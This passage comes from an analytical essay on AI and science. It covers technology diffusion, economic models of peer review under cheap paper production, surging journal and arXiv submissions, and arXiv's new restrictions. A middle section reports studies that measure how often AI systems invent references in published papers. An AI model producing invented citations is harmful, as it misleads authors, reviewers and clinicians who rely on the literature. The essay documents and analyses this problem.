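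The pattern was similar across all 304 plants. After seven years, plants that received only machines produced 12% more steel than plants that received nothing, but the advantage then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Plants that also received training produced 8% more than those with machines alone within two years, 19% more within 20 years and 49% more after 40. They did not use significantly more workers, coke or iron.

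The effect of training lasted because trained plants could replace what they had been given. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with other countries, these plants developed new steelmaking processes and adopted modern machinery as the Soviet equipment became obsolete. Plants that had received only machines upgraded no more than plants that had received nothing. Benefits spread to suppliers and customers only from the trained plants.

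This study supports a causal reading better than the other three main studies in this section. Before the transfers, the three groups of plants were similar in size, output and productivity, and their performance followed the same trend. Managers in a planned economy could gain by exaggerating their results, but Giorcelli and Li used internal reports that other people in the industry checked, and separate records of new technology were consistent with the results. No plant received training without machines, so the study can't show what training alone would have achieved.

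A finished design from an AI system is like a Soviet furnace in that a factory can use it without knowing why it works, and may benefit for several years. But Soviet deliveries stopped in 1960, while AI systems may keep supplying better designs. A factory with a steady supply would have less need to invent replacements, though it would still need someone who could notice that the copies were coming out wrong, which apparently nobody at Tangshan did.

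### How long diffusion takes

Comin and Hobijn estimated the average lag of 45 years from adoption curves, which plot the use of a technology over time. The curves for different countries look much alike, except that some start later and some stay lower. Comin and Hobijn used how far a curve is shifted to the right to estimate when the technology arrived. An earlier draft of their paper gave 47 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later study published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, covered 31 technologies, including newer ones in computing and sustainable energy, and gave 41. These estimates measure how long countries took, but they don't identify the cause of the delay. A country may have adopted tractors late because its farmers lacked skills, or because labour was so cheap that tractors weren't worth buying.

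Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a technology, but falling behind in how much they use it once they have it. Comin and Mestieri estimated how much each country uses a technology from the height of its diffusion curve, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. In their model, the two trends together explain 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. According to *How do new technologies diffuse*, developing economies use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones.

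Another way to measure the delay is to find how long ago the United States used a technology as much as another country does now. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *World Technology Usage Lags*, did this for ten technologies in 185 countries. The lags were large, often about as long as the lag in income per person, and a country that was late with one technology was usually late with the others. This suggests that general conditions, such as skills and infrastructure, matter more than the specifics of each technology.

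These studies measure delays from the point when a technology already exists, but for science the measurement should start earlier, with the research. For *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 76 large American firms about products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The firms said that about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have been substantially delayed, or never developed, without recent academic research. The average lag from the research to the first commercial use was about seven years.

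In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990), James Adams found a much longer delay. He measured the scientific literature relevant to each American manufacturing industry, and it took roughly 20 years to show up in the industry's productivity.

These estimates are compatible, because Mansfield timed the first use of research by firms that did use it, and Adams timed its effect on a whole industry. Mansfield also counted only research from the 15 years before the product appeared, so he could not have found a lag of 30 years. His figures rest on managers' judgments about what they could have done without the research, which are hard to check, while Adams's rest on a correlation over time between two things that were both growing. Neither study shows how the lag would change if the amount of research suddenly multiplied.

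### Are the lags getting shorter?

Most of the evidence suggests that lags are getting shorter. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4% a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. (This 4% measures how countries converge on each other, so it is a different quantity from the Φ in the worked example, which happens to have the same value.) Mansfield's later survey found an average lag of about six years from academic research to commercial use, slightly less than before. Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the data, since a technology invented in 1990 has not had time to show an 80-year lag.

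American adults have taken up AI tools faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two.

The world as a whole is further behind. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The company's next report put the second-quarter figure at 18.8%, with 28.8% in the richer Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to *微软报告* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

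Both reports describe a widening gap between North and South. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But usage in the North was about 1.75 times usage in the South at the start and about 1.78 times at the end, so both grew at nearly the same proportional rate. If adoption follows the usual curve, the gap in points should widen for a while and then narrow as the North runs out of new users. It will narrow only partway if the South levels off at a lower rate of usage, as it has with many earlier technologies.

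Limited internet access and digital skills may slow the adoption of AI in the South. Microsoft reports that 66% of people there have internet access, compared with 90% in the North, and 48% have basic digital skills, compared with 70%. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak management and institutions as obstacles. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI use in 147 economies was strongly correlated with GDP. The paper developed Microsoft's measure of AI use from data on the use of Microsoft's own products.

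These figures also rest on a broad definition of adoption. Microsoft counts anyone who has used a generative AI product during the period, so its figures are a better measure of how far the technology has spread than of how intensively people use it. Use at work is often much lower. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that 12% of European workers used generative AI in their jobs in 2024, and cites a 2025 survey in which about a third of Europeans had used it for any purpose in the previous three months. None of these figures measure how fast anyone takes up the science that AI produces. That can take much longer than starting to use a chatbot, because a new alloy may require a new furnace and a new medicine has to go through trials.

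### Could AI do the work of dictionaries and engineers?

AI systems can already do part of what Japan's government translators did. They can translate a manual for a single reader in minutes, so it no longer matters much whether a publisher could recover the cost of translating it. Language still seems to affect who benefits. Microsoft reports that AI scores on Japanese professional exams rose from about 51% to over 90% across model generations. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea, and Microsoft attributes some of this to better performance in local languages. The evidence is mostly that usage grew as the models improved. But new national policies were also taking effect in Japan during that period, and some of the new models added other attractive features, such as image generation.

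Inventing words may be harder to automate than translating them. If an AI-generated proof depends on an object that no mathematician has named, readers of English lack a word for it, just as Japanese readers in 1860 lacked words for many Western ideas. An AI system can make up a name at once, but the name is useful only when people agree on it and know what it refers to. Reaching that point is part of digestion, and the Japanese experience suggests that it happens faster when somebody pays for the work and sets a standard.

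The Soviet experts taught mathematics, physics and chemistry, which an AI tutor could now teach almost anywhere. The tutor also would not have to wait for a translator, which might have changed the outcome at Tangshan. The experts also taught work habits, such as having each shift inspect the machines before handing them to the next. Much of this teaching depends on watching people at a furnace and seeing what they do wrong. Cameras and sensors could let an AI system do some of it, but a factory would have to install them and workers would have to take the advice.

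An AI tutor could be valuable even if it taught less well than a visiting engineer, because there were never enough engineers. According to Soviet records, 5,092 technical staff worked in China between 1952 and 1959, and in 1876 Japan was spending about 2% of its government budget on foreign workers. If AI tutoring is cheap enough to reach every plant, the absorption rate Φ could rise a great deal. The usage figures don't show whether this is happening, because they don't separate people who learn from an AI system from those who just ask it for an answer.

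That difference matters if access ends. When the Soviet experts left in 1960, they took their technical documents with them. Nine plants had received only 32 to 35 of their planned 36 months of training, but their engineers kept what they had learned. If a plant relied on a foreign AI service and its own staff had learned little from it, the plant would lose most of its expertise when it lost the service.

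## Economic models of research when checking is scarce

If AI speeds up every part of a research project except the checking, the checking soon takes up most of the time. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole system. The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same reasoning to research. If a share α of the work goes s times faster and the rest goes at its old speed, then

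overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − α) + α/s)

Suppose a project takes twelve months, eight for analysis and writing and four for checking. If AI makes the analysis and writing ten times faster, they take 0.8 months and the whole project takes 4.8 months, which is 2.5 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave four months of checking, so the project could be at most three times faster.

The formula assumes that tasks cannot replace one another, so the project needs four months of checking no matter how good the analysis is. But better analysis sometimes reduces the checking needed, as when a good simulation rules out half of the planned experiments. Jones's full model allows for this with a parameter for the strength of bottlenecks, and Jones cites estimates of it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. At the median estimate, and with α measured as a share of the budget, the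 same tenfold improvement makes the project about 3.4 times faster, and the limit on the speedup is nine times instead of three. The parameter estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not hold for AI.

Jones finds that the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In one example, if AI becomes infinitely good at a quarter of the research work that people do now and takes it over, progress speeds up at most fourfold. If AI takes over 90% of that work, the limit is 225-fold. Similarly, computers do in a minute a calculation that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate. Checking is one of the tasks that AI might take over, and Jones suggests that AI's ability to verify its own work may be critical to how widely researchers can use it.

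In this model, speeding up one task never slows research down. A slowdown requires something else to go wrong, such as editors losing the ability to tell which papers deserve a careful check.

### Why editors need papers to be costly

Achim builds a model of peer review in which editors lose that ability. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. The editor announces in advance how thoroughly reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Researchers want reviewers to confirm as much value in their work as possible, but producing that work uses their own resources. Reviewers volunteer more time when an average hour of reviewing establishes more knowledge.

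Suppose that ambitious papers get a thorough review and modest papers a brief one. For a researcher with a weak idea, a thorough review would be worth 2 units of effort, because the idea might turn out to be right. But writing an ambitious paper takes this researcher 4 more units of effort than writing a modest one, so the researcher writes the modest one. The editor can then treat scope as a sign of quality. If AI reduces the effort of producing papers to a quarter, the extra effort falls to 1 unit, and the researcher with the weak idea writes an ambitious paper too.

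The editor could respond by demanding even more of ambitious papers, which would make them hard to produce again. But reviewers have to examine everything that authors add. Achim proves that if the editor keeps the weak researcher's potential gain from imitation fixed, deterring imitation this way eventually takes more reviewer time than any given budget allows. The editor could also reduce the gain from imitation by reviewing ambitious papers less thoroughly and modest ones more thoroughly, but that takes reviewers away from the papers where they would establish the most. A third option is to stop trying to deter imitation and treat every paper alike.

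Even with the best mix of these responses, once technology passes a certain level, reviewers with a given number of hours never verify more knowledge as papers become easier to produce, and may verify less. The proof compares two dates, both past that level. Papers were harder to produce at the earlier date, so weak researchers had even less reason to imitate strong ones. The editor could therefore have used the later date's best editorial rule at the earlier date and verified just as much knowledge, so the best rule for the earlier date must have been at least as good.

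Reviewers can make the loss bigger by volunteering fewer hours when each hour establishes less. In a version of the model with a simple formula for the burden of reviewing, if 10% fewer hours would mean 5% less verified knowledge, the reviewers' withdrawal turns an initial loss of 3% into one of about 4%.

Verified knowledge declines in the model entirely because the editor loses information about which papers are good. The decline does not require more papers, because the number of researchers is fixed. If the editor could see quality directly, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge.

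### An example with 100 reviewer hours

Achim also gives a formula for what reviewers achieve. For papers of equal scope, the chance that h hours of review will confirm a paper is

π × (1 − e^(−λh))

where π is the probability that the paper is sound and λ is the rate at which a reviewer finds decisive evidence for a sound paper. The table is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes 100 reviewer hours, split equally between the papers, and a discovery rate of 0.2 an hour.

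| Papers | Hours for each | Sound papers expected | Results confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, each 50% likely to be sound | 5 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 100, each 50% likely to be sound | 1 | 50 | 9.1 |
| 20 that are 50% likely and 80 that are 10% likely, all looking the same | 1 | 18 | 3.3 |

Eighty more good papers increase the number of confirmed results, although each paper gets much less attention. Eighty poor papers cut that number roughly in half, but only because the editor can't recognise them. An editor who could tell them apart from the original 20 would spend all 100 hours on those 20 and still confirm 6.3 results. Otherwise, confirming 6.3 results would take about 216 reviewer hours.

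The 9.1 is probably too optimistic, because the formula makes the first hour on a paper the most productive. Suppose a reviewer needs an hour to read each paper before starting to check it. Twenty good papers would then yield 5.5 confirmed results. With 100, the editor would do best to have about 26 reviewed and ignore the rest, but this would raise the yield only slightly, to 5.6.

There is some evidence that visible signs of quality are becoming less useful. Achim cites Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that more sophisticated writing went with a lower chance of publication among manuscripts written with AI assistance, but a higher chance among those written without it. Achim also cites Galdin and Silbert, who found that generative AI made tailored job applications a weaker signal, so employers had more trouble identifying better workers.

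Real editors, however, can look beyond a paper's scope to its author's record, or ask for the data and code. A good record is hard to fake with AI, though relying on it would favour established researchers over newcomers. Achim also assumes that AI makes papers easier to write but not easier to check. This usefully isolates one effect, but a forecast would also have to include AI's effect on checking. The model also doesn't specify how easy papers must become to write before the decline begins, so we can't use it to judge whether journals have reached that point.

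### More submissions, worse reviews

In Achim's formula, reviewers never confirm a false result. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) presents a different model that centers on reviewers' mistakes. In this model, an elite journal has room for a fixed share of all papers. Authors know roughly how good their papers are and submit them only if the chance of acceptance justifies the cost. If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, submitting makes sense when the chance of acceptance is at least 20%. Authors with weaker papers don't submit them, which saves the journal a lot of sorting.

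When reviewers make more mistakes, a weak paper has a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit one. Editors then have to overwork their best reviewers or turn to less suitable ones. Reviews become less accurate, which attracts still more weak papers. This feedback amplifies any initial rise in submissions. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that papers posted to arXiv rose by 26.8% between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Many of those papers will presumably also go to journals.

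Bergstrom and Gross call this a "meltdown", but that sounds worse than what happens in their examples, where the system settles at a heavier workload and less accurate reviews. They are mainly concerned with the growing career reward for publishing in top journals, but only the ratio of reward to cost matters in their model. Halving the cost of submitting would lower the minimum chance of acceptance that makes it worthwhile from 20% to 10%, as would doubling the reward. AI may not lower the cost that much, because part of it is the delay while an author waits for an elite journal to decide, and making papers easier to write doesn't shorten that delay.

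Competing journals add to reviewers' work because authors can send a paper rejected by one journal to another. Bergstrom and Gross consider an extreme case in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and can resubmit them forever. Only authors with the best papers submit, and all of those papers are eventually published. Reviewers serve only to keep each submission's odds of acceptance low enough to discourage everyone else. In a more realistic example, adding journals gave reviewers more work but also improved the papers that the journals published, so heavier workloads for reviewers alone don't show that published science is getting worse.

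The two models could be tested against each other. If reviews became more accurate again after journals limited submissions, that would support Bergstrom and Gross's account. If reviewers kept establishing less per hour even at journals where submissions were steady, Achim's would look more likely.

### Acting without a check

In both models, results go through review before they count for anything. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, study a whole economy in which firms can use AI's work without checking it. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the work is

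cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the work comes out and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn that a start-up was a bad bet. Catalini and colleagues count the waiting as a cost because somebody is responsible for the outcome all that time. If AI does a task cheaply but verifying it costs more than the firm will pay, the firm may profit from using the work unchecked, especially if other people bear some of the damage. That is one way for unexamined uptake to spread even if every firm is acting sensibly in its own interest.

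Checking could also become more expensive over time, because people gain much of their experience from routine work, which AI is taking over. In the simplest version of the model, if people spend 80% less time practising, their experience eventually falls by 80% too, and each check costs five times as much. Catalini and colleagues propose replacing the lost work with simulated practice. If they are right about how expertise develops, a shortage of verification and a loss of human understanding would make each other worse.

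They also conclude that society's capacity to verify strictly caps the value of AI's work, but their equations support a weaker claim. Only the verifiable share of AI labour counts as productive. If that share stays at 40% while AI labour grows tenfold, productive AI labour also grows tenfold. Output grows by less, because it also depends on scarce human judgment, but it isn't capped. The bigger danger in the equations is the damage from unverified work, which also grows tenfold if AI's reliability stays the same and could eventually outweigh the gains. Firms could avoid that damage by not using work they can't check.

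The model also treats unverified work as worthless at best. That is too harsh, since an unchecked result may still be correct and useful.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to make checking faster. In the example with 80 poor papers, doubling the rate at which reviewers find decisive evidence raises the number of confirmed results from 3.3 to 5.9. Achim shows that better checking technology never reduces verified knowledge in the model. It can also attract more volunteers, because each hour of their work does more good. Software that checks calculations or code would help. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, though they assume this effect and do not measure it.

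Editors could also screen papers better before sending them to reviewers. If a quick first look removed three-quarters of the poor papers in the example, reviewers would confirm 4.7 results instead of 3.3. Achim finds that reliable early information becomes more valuable as papers get easier to produce, as long as authors can't manipulate it. In Bergstrom and Gross's examples with one elite journal, rejecting some papers without review benefits authors, readers and reviewers, although the benefit shrinks if the editor's first impressions are inaccurate. Journals that share a pool of reviewers will probably reject too few papers without review, because each journal gets the full benefit of a review, while the harm from tiring out reviewers is spread across all the journals.

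Submission fees can restore the deterrent that lower production costs remove, but only if the fees are higher for more ambitious papers. The weak researcher in the earlier example would gain 2 units by writing an ambitious paper instead of a modest one, and doing so now costs 1 unit extra. An additional fee of 1.5 for ambitious papers would raise that extra cost to 2.5, so the researcher would go back to writing a modest one. A flat fee would add the same amount to the cost of either paper, so it might stop some people from submitting but wouldn't help the editor tell the rest apart. Journals' fees are typically flat. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals by Fourie, in which 22.6% charged for submission, with a median fee of $143.

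Other economists have studied fees as a way to limit submissions. According to Achim, Cotton showed in 2013 that fees and slow decisions both discourage authors who have little chance of acceptance, and Lopez-Lira and Seyfi found in 2026 that well-chosen fees can prevent the welfare losses from a flood of AI-assisted papers. Bergstrom and Gross are more sceptical, because fees favour authors whose institutions can pay, and a journal that raised its fees might lose its best authors to competitors.

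Quotas avoid the problem of money. Lawford studies them as a form of self-screening. An author who may submit only two papers has a reason to pick the best two, so the journal benefits from the author's knowledge of which papers are best. arXiv's limit of two papers a month could have this effect on prolific authors, but it doesn't screen out a weak paper from an author who has only one.

Bergstrom and Gross would also consider paying reviewers. Journals could then recruit more good reviewers when submissions rise, which would break the feedback loop. Some people who now review out of duty might stop if the pay seemed insulting, but recent experiments with modest payments have made reviews faster, at least in the short run. Achim analyses a more radical arrangement, in which authors buy the reviewer time that their papers use. People who submit weak papers would then pay the full cost of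 a thorough review, so the editor wouldn't need to identify them. However, paying reviewers by the hour doesn't guarantee careful work.

Some of Bergstrom and Gross's other suggestions could start sooner. Editors could judge more revised papers without sending them back to reviewers, and journals could pass reviews of a rejected paper on to the next journal. Reducing the career rewards for publishing in elite journals would address a deeper cause, but no single journal can do that. Those rewards also encourage researchers to work hard and take risks, so Bergstrom and Gross are unsure whether reducing them would benefit science.

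### Could less verified knowledge still be an improvement?

Achim's model does not settle whether society loses when verified knowledge falls, because AI also reduces the resources spent on producing papers. Suppose a field verifies knowledge worth 100 units in a year, and spends 40 on producing papers and 20 on reviewing them. The net benefit is 40. AI then cuts spending on production to 10, verified knowledge falls to 95, and reviewers withdraw a little, which lowers spending on reviewing to 19. The net benefit rises to 66. If verified knowledge had fallen to 65 instead, the net benefit would have dropped to 36.

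This calculation counts only knowledge that has passed review. It leaves out the benefit of unchecked papers that are right and the harm from relying on those that are wrong. A false theorem that nobody uses can wait years for review without hurting anyone, but a doctor who prescribes a drug based on an unchecked paper may injure a patient the same day.

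## Journals and preprint servers: more papers than reviewers

Journals are receiving far more papers than they did two years ago. Achim collected the annual figures in the table from the organisations' own reports. The figures for 2026 come from RELX (2026), which owns Elsevier, and from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

| Submissions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
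|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 3.5 million | over 4.2 million | up over 20% in the first half |
| Springer Nature | under 2.4 million | 3.1 million | |
| arXiv | 248,823 | 284,486 | 42,152 in October alone |

The number of scientific publications grew by about 4–6% a year for much of the twentieth century, so these are large increases. They may overstate the growth in research, because a paper that two journals reject and a third accepts counts as three submissions.

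RELX reports that the number of articles Elsevier published grew by 7% in the first half of 2026, rather than by 20%. RELX (2025) gave 10% for the same months a year earlier. Editors seem to be coping by turning more papers away, but the amount of work that passes review is still growing. By the first section's test, that growth is evidence against a verification bottleneck at Elsevier, but only if articles published in 2026 were checked as well as those published in 2024.

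### Reviewers

The best figures on reviewers come from Silverchair (2026), whose ScholarOne system handles submissions for many journals. Reviewers on that system accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Silverchair also reports that editors now send 4.5 invitations for every review they secure, up from 2.3, which is the same decline expressed as a reciprocal (1/0.22 is about 4.5).

The acceptance rate can fall without anyone doing less work. If someone agrees to four reviews a year and their invitations rise from ten to twenty, their acceptance rate halves. The total number of reviews matters more, and it seems to have stayed roughly level. But the pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so the average person in it agreed to about a third fewer reviews.

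Submissions have since accelerated. Dahl (2026), who runs ScholarOne, reports that they grew by 17% in the first quarter of 2025 and by 33% in the first quarter of 2026, or 56% over the two years. If the number of reviews has stayed level, each submission now gets about a third less reviewing. Silverchair still describes the system as under strain but not in collapse and, fairly candidly for a vendor, warns that publishers, vendors and funders all benefit from talk of a crisis.

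Much of the reviewer shortage is older than AI. Achim cites a study by Fox and colleagues of six journals in ecology and evolution, where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Nee and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of articles published worldwide grew from 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. Some of this growth may have been good for science. In *The strain on scientific publishing* (2024), Hanson, Barreiro and colleagues argue that journals should make room for growth that comes from correcting old biases, such as the preference for positive results.

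*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year for the first eight years and about 40% a year for the next two. Nee and colleagues found that mathematics submissions kept pace with a weighted mix of other fields until the end of 2025, then rose 12% above it in the first eight months of 2026. Single-author papers rose by 55%. AI is a good explanation for the recent surge, but reviewers were already turning down more invitations in 2015, which AI can't explain.

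### More papers, with longer words

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues measured how researchers' output changes when they start writing with AI. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences).

To identify AI users, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared the two versions to find which words the model used more often. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if it contained enough of those words. They treated a scientist as an adopter from the first such paper onwards, and compared the change in adopters' output with that of similar scientists who had not adopted AI. They excluded the core areas of AI research, which were growing quickly anyway.

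After adopting AI, researchers posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase ranged from 24%, for researchers on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89%, for researchers on bioRxiv with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This is what one would expect if AI mostly saved people the trouble of writing in a second language.

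These numbers may be too high. The detector has more chances to flag someone who happens to write a lot of papers in a given year, so the date of "adoption" may partly reflect a busy period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown causation. Paper counts are also a poor measure of scientific output, since an author can split one study into three papers. On the other hand, the data stop in June 2024, and current models can do much more of the research than the models available then.

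The second finding is the reversal that Achim cites. More complex writing went with a lower chance of publication for AI-assisted papers but a higher chance for other papers, and promotional language showed the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract with a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, and counted a paper as published if it had appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024.

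Publication is a crude measure of quality, and some of these preprints had only a few months to get published. So Kusumegi and colleagues repeated the test using reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and found the same pattern.

The formula measures the length of words and sentences, which is not the same as good writing. The reversal might mean that AI makes weak research look stronger, or that the authors who left the most AI text unrevised were careless about other things too. An editor who knew which papers were AI-assisted could use the reversed pattern to pick out weak ones, but detectors make mistakes and the words that models overuse change. Without knowing which papers used AI, an editor can't learn much from fluent prose. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded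 with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen", but the argument underneath isn't quite there.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that if editors fall back on authors' reputations and universities to judge papers, researchers outside the English-speaking world could lose much of what they have gained from AI.

The study also found that adopters were about 12% more likely to cite books, and that the papers they cited were slightly newer and no more famous. This is encouraging for absorption, because AI may be helping adopters find work they would otherwise have missed.

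### References to papers that don't exist

AI systems sometimes make up references, and these are useful to anyone studying unchecked work. If a published paper cites a source that doesn't exist, its authors, reviewers and editor all failed to look it up.

Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references. Their software compared each reference with the database record for its identifier. If the titles didn't match, it searched four large databases for the cited title and counted the reference as invented if none of them had it. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference. In 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

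Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found that about 91% of the references the software flagged as invented really were. We don't know how many invented references it missed. It also skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, and I expect invented references to lack one more often than real ones do.

About 91% of the papers with invented references had only one or two, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The rate of invented references was 57% higher in review articles, which doctors use for an overview of the evidence, than in other papers. Topaz and colleagues note that paper mills (businesses that sell fake or worthless papers to people who need publications) and changes in which journals the database covers may explain part of the rise in invented references.

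Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles, and recorded the share they couldn't find anywhere. Before 2023 this share was small and steady, and came mostly from formatting problems and obscure sources. They treated any excess over that level as invented references. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. For the whole of 2025 they estimate 146,932 invented references.

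In August 2025, nearly two-thirds of the estimated total came from peer-reviewed papers in PubMed Central, although people often describe this as a problem with preprints. The estimate for PubMed Central that month alone is 8,140, about twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. Part of the gap must come from the references that Topaz and colleagues skipped, and Zhao and colleagues may also be counting some real papers whose titles an AI garbled badly. Nobody knows the true number to within a factor of ten, but both studies show a steep rise starting in mid-2024.

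Even reviewers who know AI well seem to miss invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with such references at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

Existing checks catch some invented references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted, even though moderators don't systematically check references. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got through moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

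An invented reference doesn't make a paper's result wrong, and references in medical papers were often faulty long before AI. Topaz and colleagues cite reviews that found errors in about one in four. It is more serious that publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works. Some of the invented references had also already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews that inform clinical care. These references were accepted without being checked, but no one has yet shown that a harmful treatment was adopted in the same way.

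This is also one of the easiest checks in science, because a computer can look up a title in seconds. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to do it for every manuscript before review, and there is little reason not to. But it won't fix the underlying problem, because a careless author can run the same software, replace the invented references and submit a paper that is no better. Zhao and colleagues point out that it is much harder to detect when a real paper is cited for a claim it doesn't contain.

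### Papers by formula

Public health surveys make another kind of weak paper easy to produce. Suppose a survey records 50 facts about people's diets and habits, and which of 40 diseases they have. That gives 2,000 pairs to test, and at the usual standard of significance about 100 of them will look connected by chance. AI could analyze each of these and write it up as a paper within hours. A reviewer may find nothing wrong with one of these papers because it doesn't show the other 1,999 tests.

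*Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) found 341 papers that linked a single factor to a single condition using NHANES, a large American health survey. About four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 by early October. The publisher Frontiers now requires added validation for papers based on public health datasets. Finding the same link in a separate dataset would be good validation, since chance patterns seldom repeat. But researchers without grants can often get only free public data, and a second dataset may cost money.

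Leading journals were publishing many formulaic papers before chatbots were widely available. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* describes software that flags papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of retracted papers from paper mills. It flagged 3,383 of the 28,991 cancer papers published in the top tenth of journals in 2022, nearly 12%. This resemblance doesn't prove that a paper is fake, but even if half of the flags were wrong, peer review at these journals was letting through a lot of bad work.

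### What arXiv has done

arXiv has brought in four restrictions in a year. Its moderators are volunteers who check whether a paper is suitable and meets basic standards, and they don't review it as a journal would.

arXiv's first restriction, in October 2025, covered review articles and position papers in computer science. Authors must now show that such a paper has passed peer review. 404 Media reported that arXiv's staff said they were getting hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". In January 2026, arXiv began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address had previously been enough. Gault (2026) describes the sequence.

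The third, in May, was a one-year ban for authors who submit AI text they plainly haven't checked. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as invented references or a leftover note from the chatbot telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, argued that if authors didn't check the AI's output, readers can't trust anything in the paper. He said that after the ban, authors would have to get their papers accepted by a peer-reviewed outlet before submitting them to arXiv. The scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv will ask for this only in some cases, and typically drops the condition after three such papers.

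In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity specialist Anna Abalkina welcomed arXiv's ban because it is aimed mainly at paper mills and authors can appeal. Reese Richardson, another specialist in the field, doubted that arXiv could enforce it. Thousands of manuscripts a year may contain invented references, and staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. Pursuing only a few cases would do little to deter authors.

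Richardson is right about the workload. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues doesn't help much either, because it gives a total without identifying offenders. But the ban may still deter ordinary researchers, since checking their references takes about an hour and losing arXiv for a year could damage their careers. It will do less to deter a paper mill that can submit under another name.

The cap of two submissions a month followed in October. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who far exceeded it. September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich, whom Gault quotes, defends the cap on grounds of fairness, because a small proportion of authors send in many poor papers and use up the moderators' time, so everyone else's work can wait days or weeks.

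The next day, the biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objected that arXiv's cap sets the pace of science by the hours its volunteers can spare, when a researcher with AI tools can now go from one question to the next in days. She had Claude organise her post from her complaints. Rejected papers also count towards the cap. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that the cap applies to whoever submits the paper, so a large team can get around it by taking turns.

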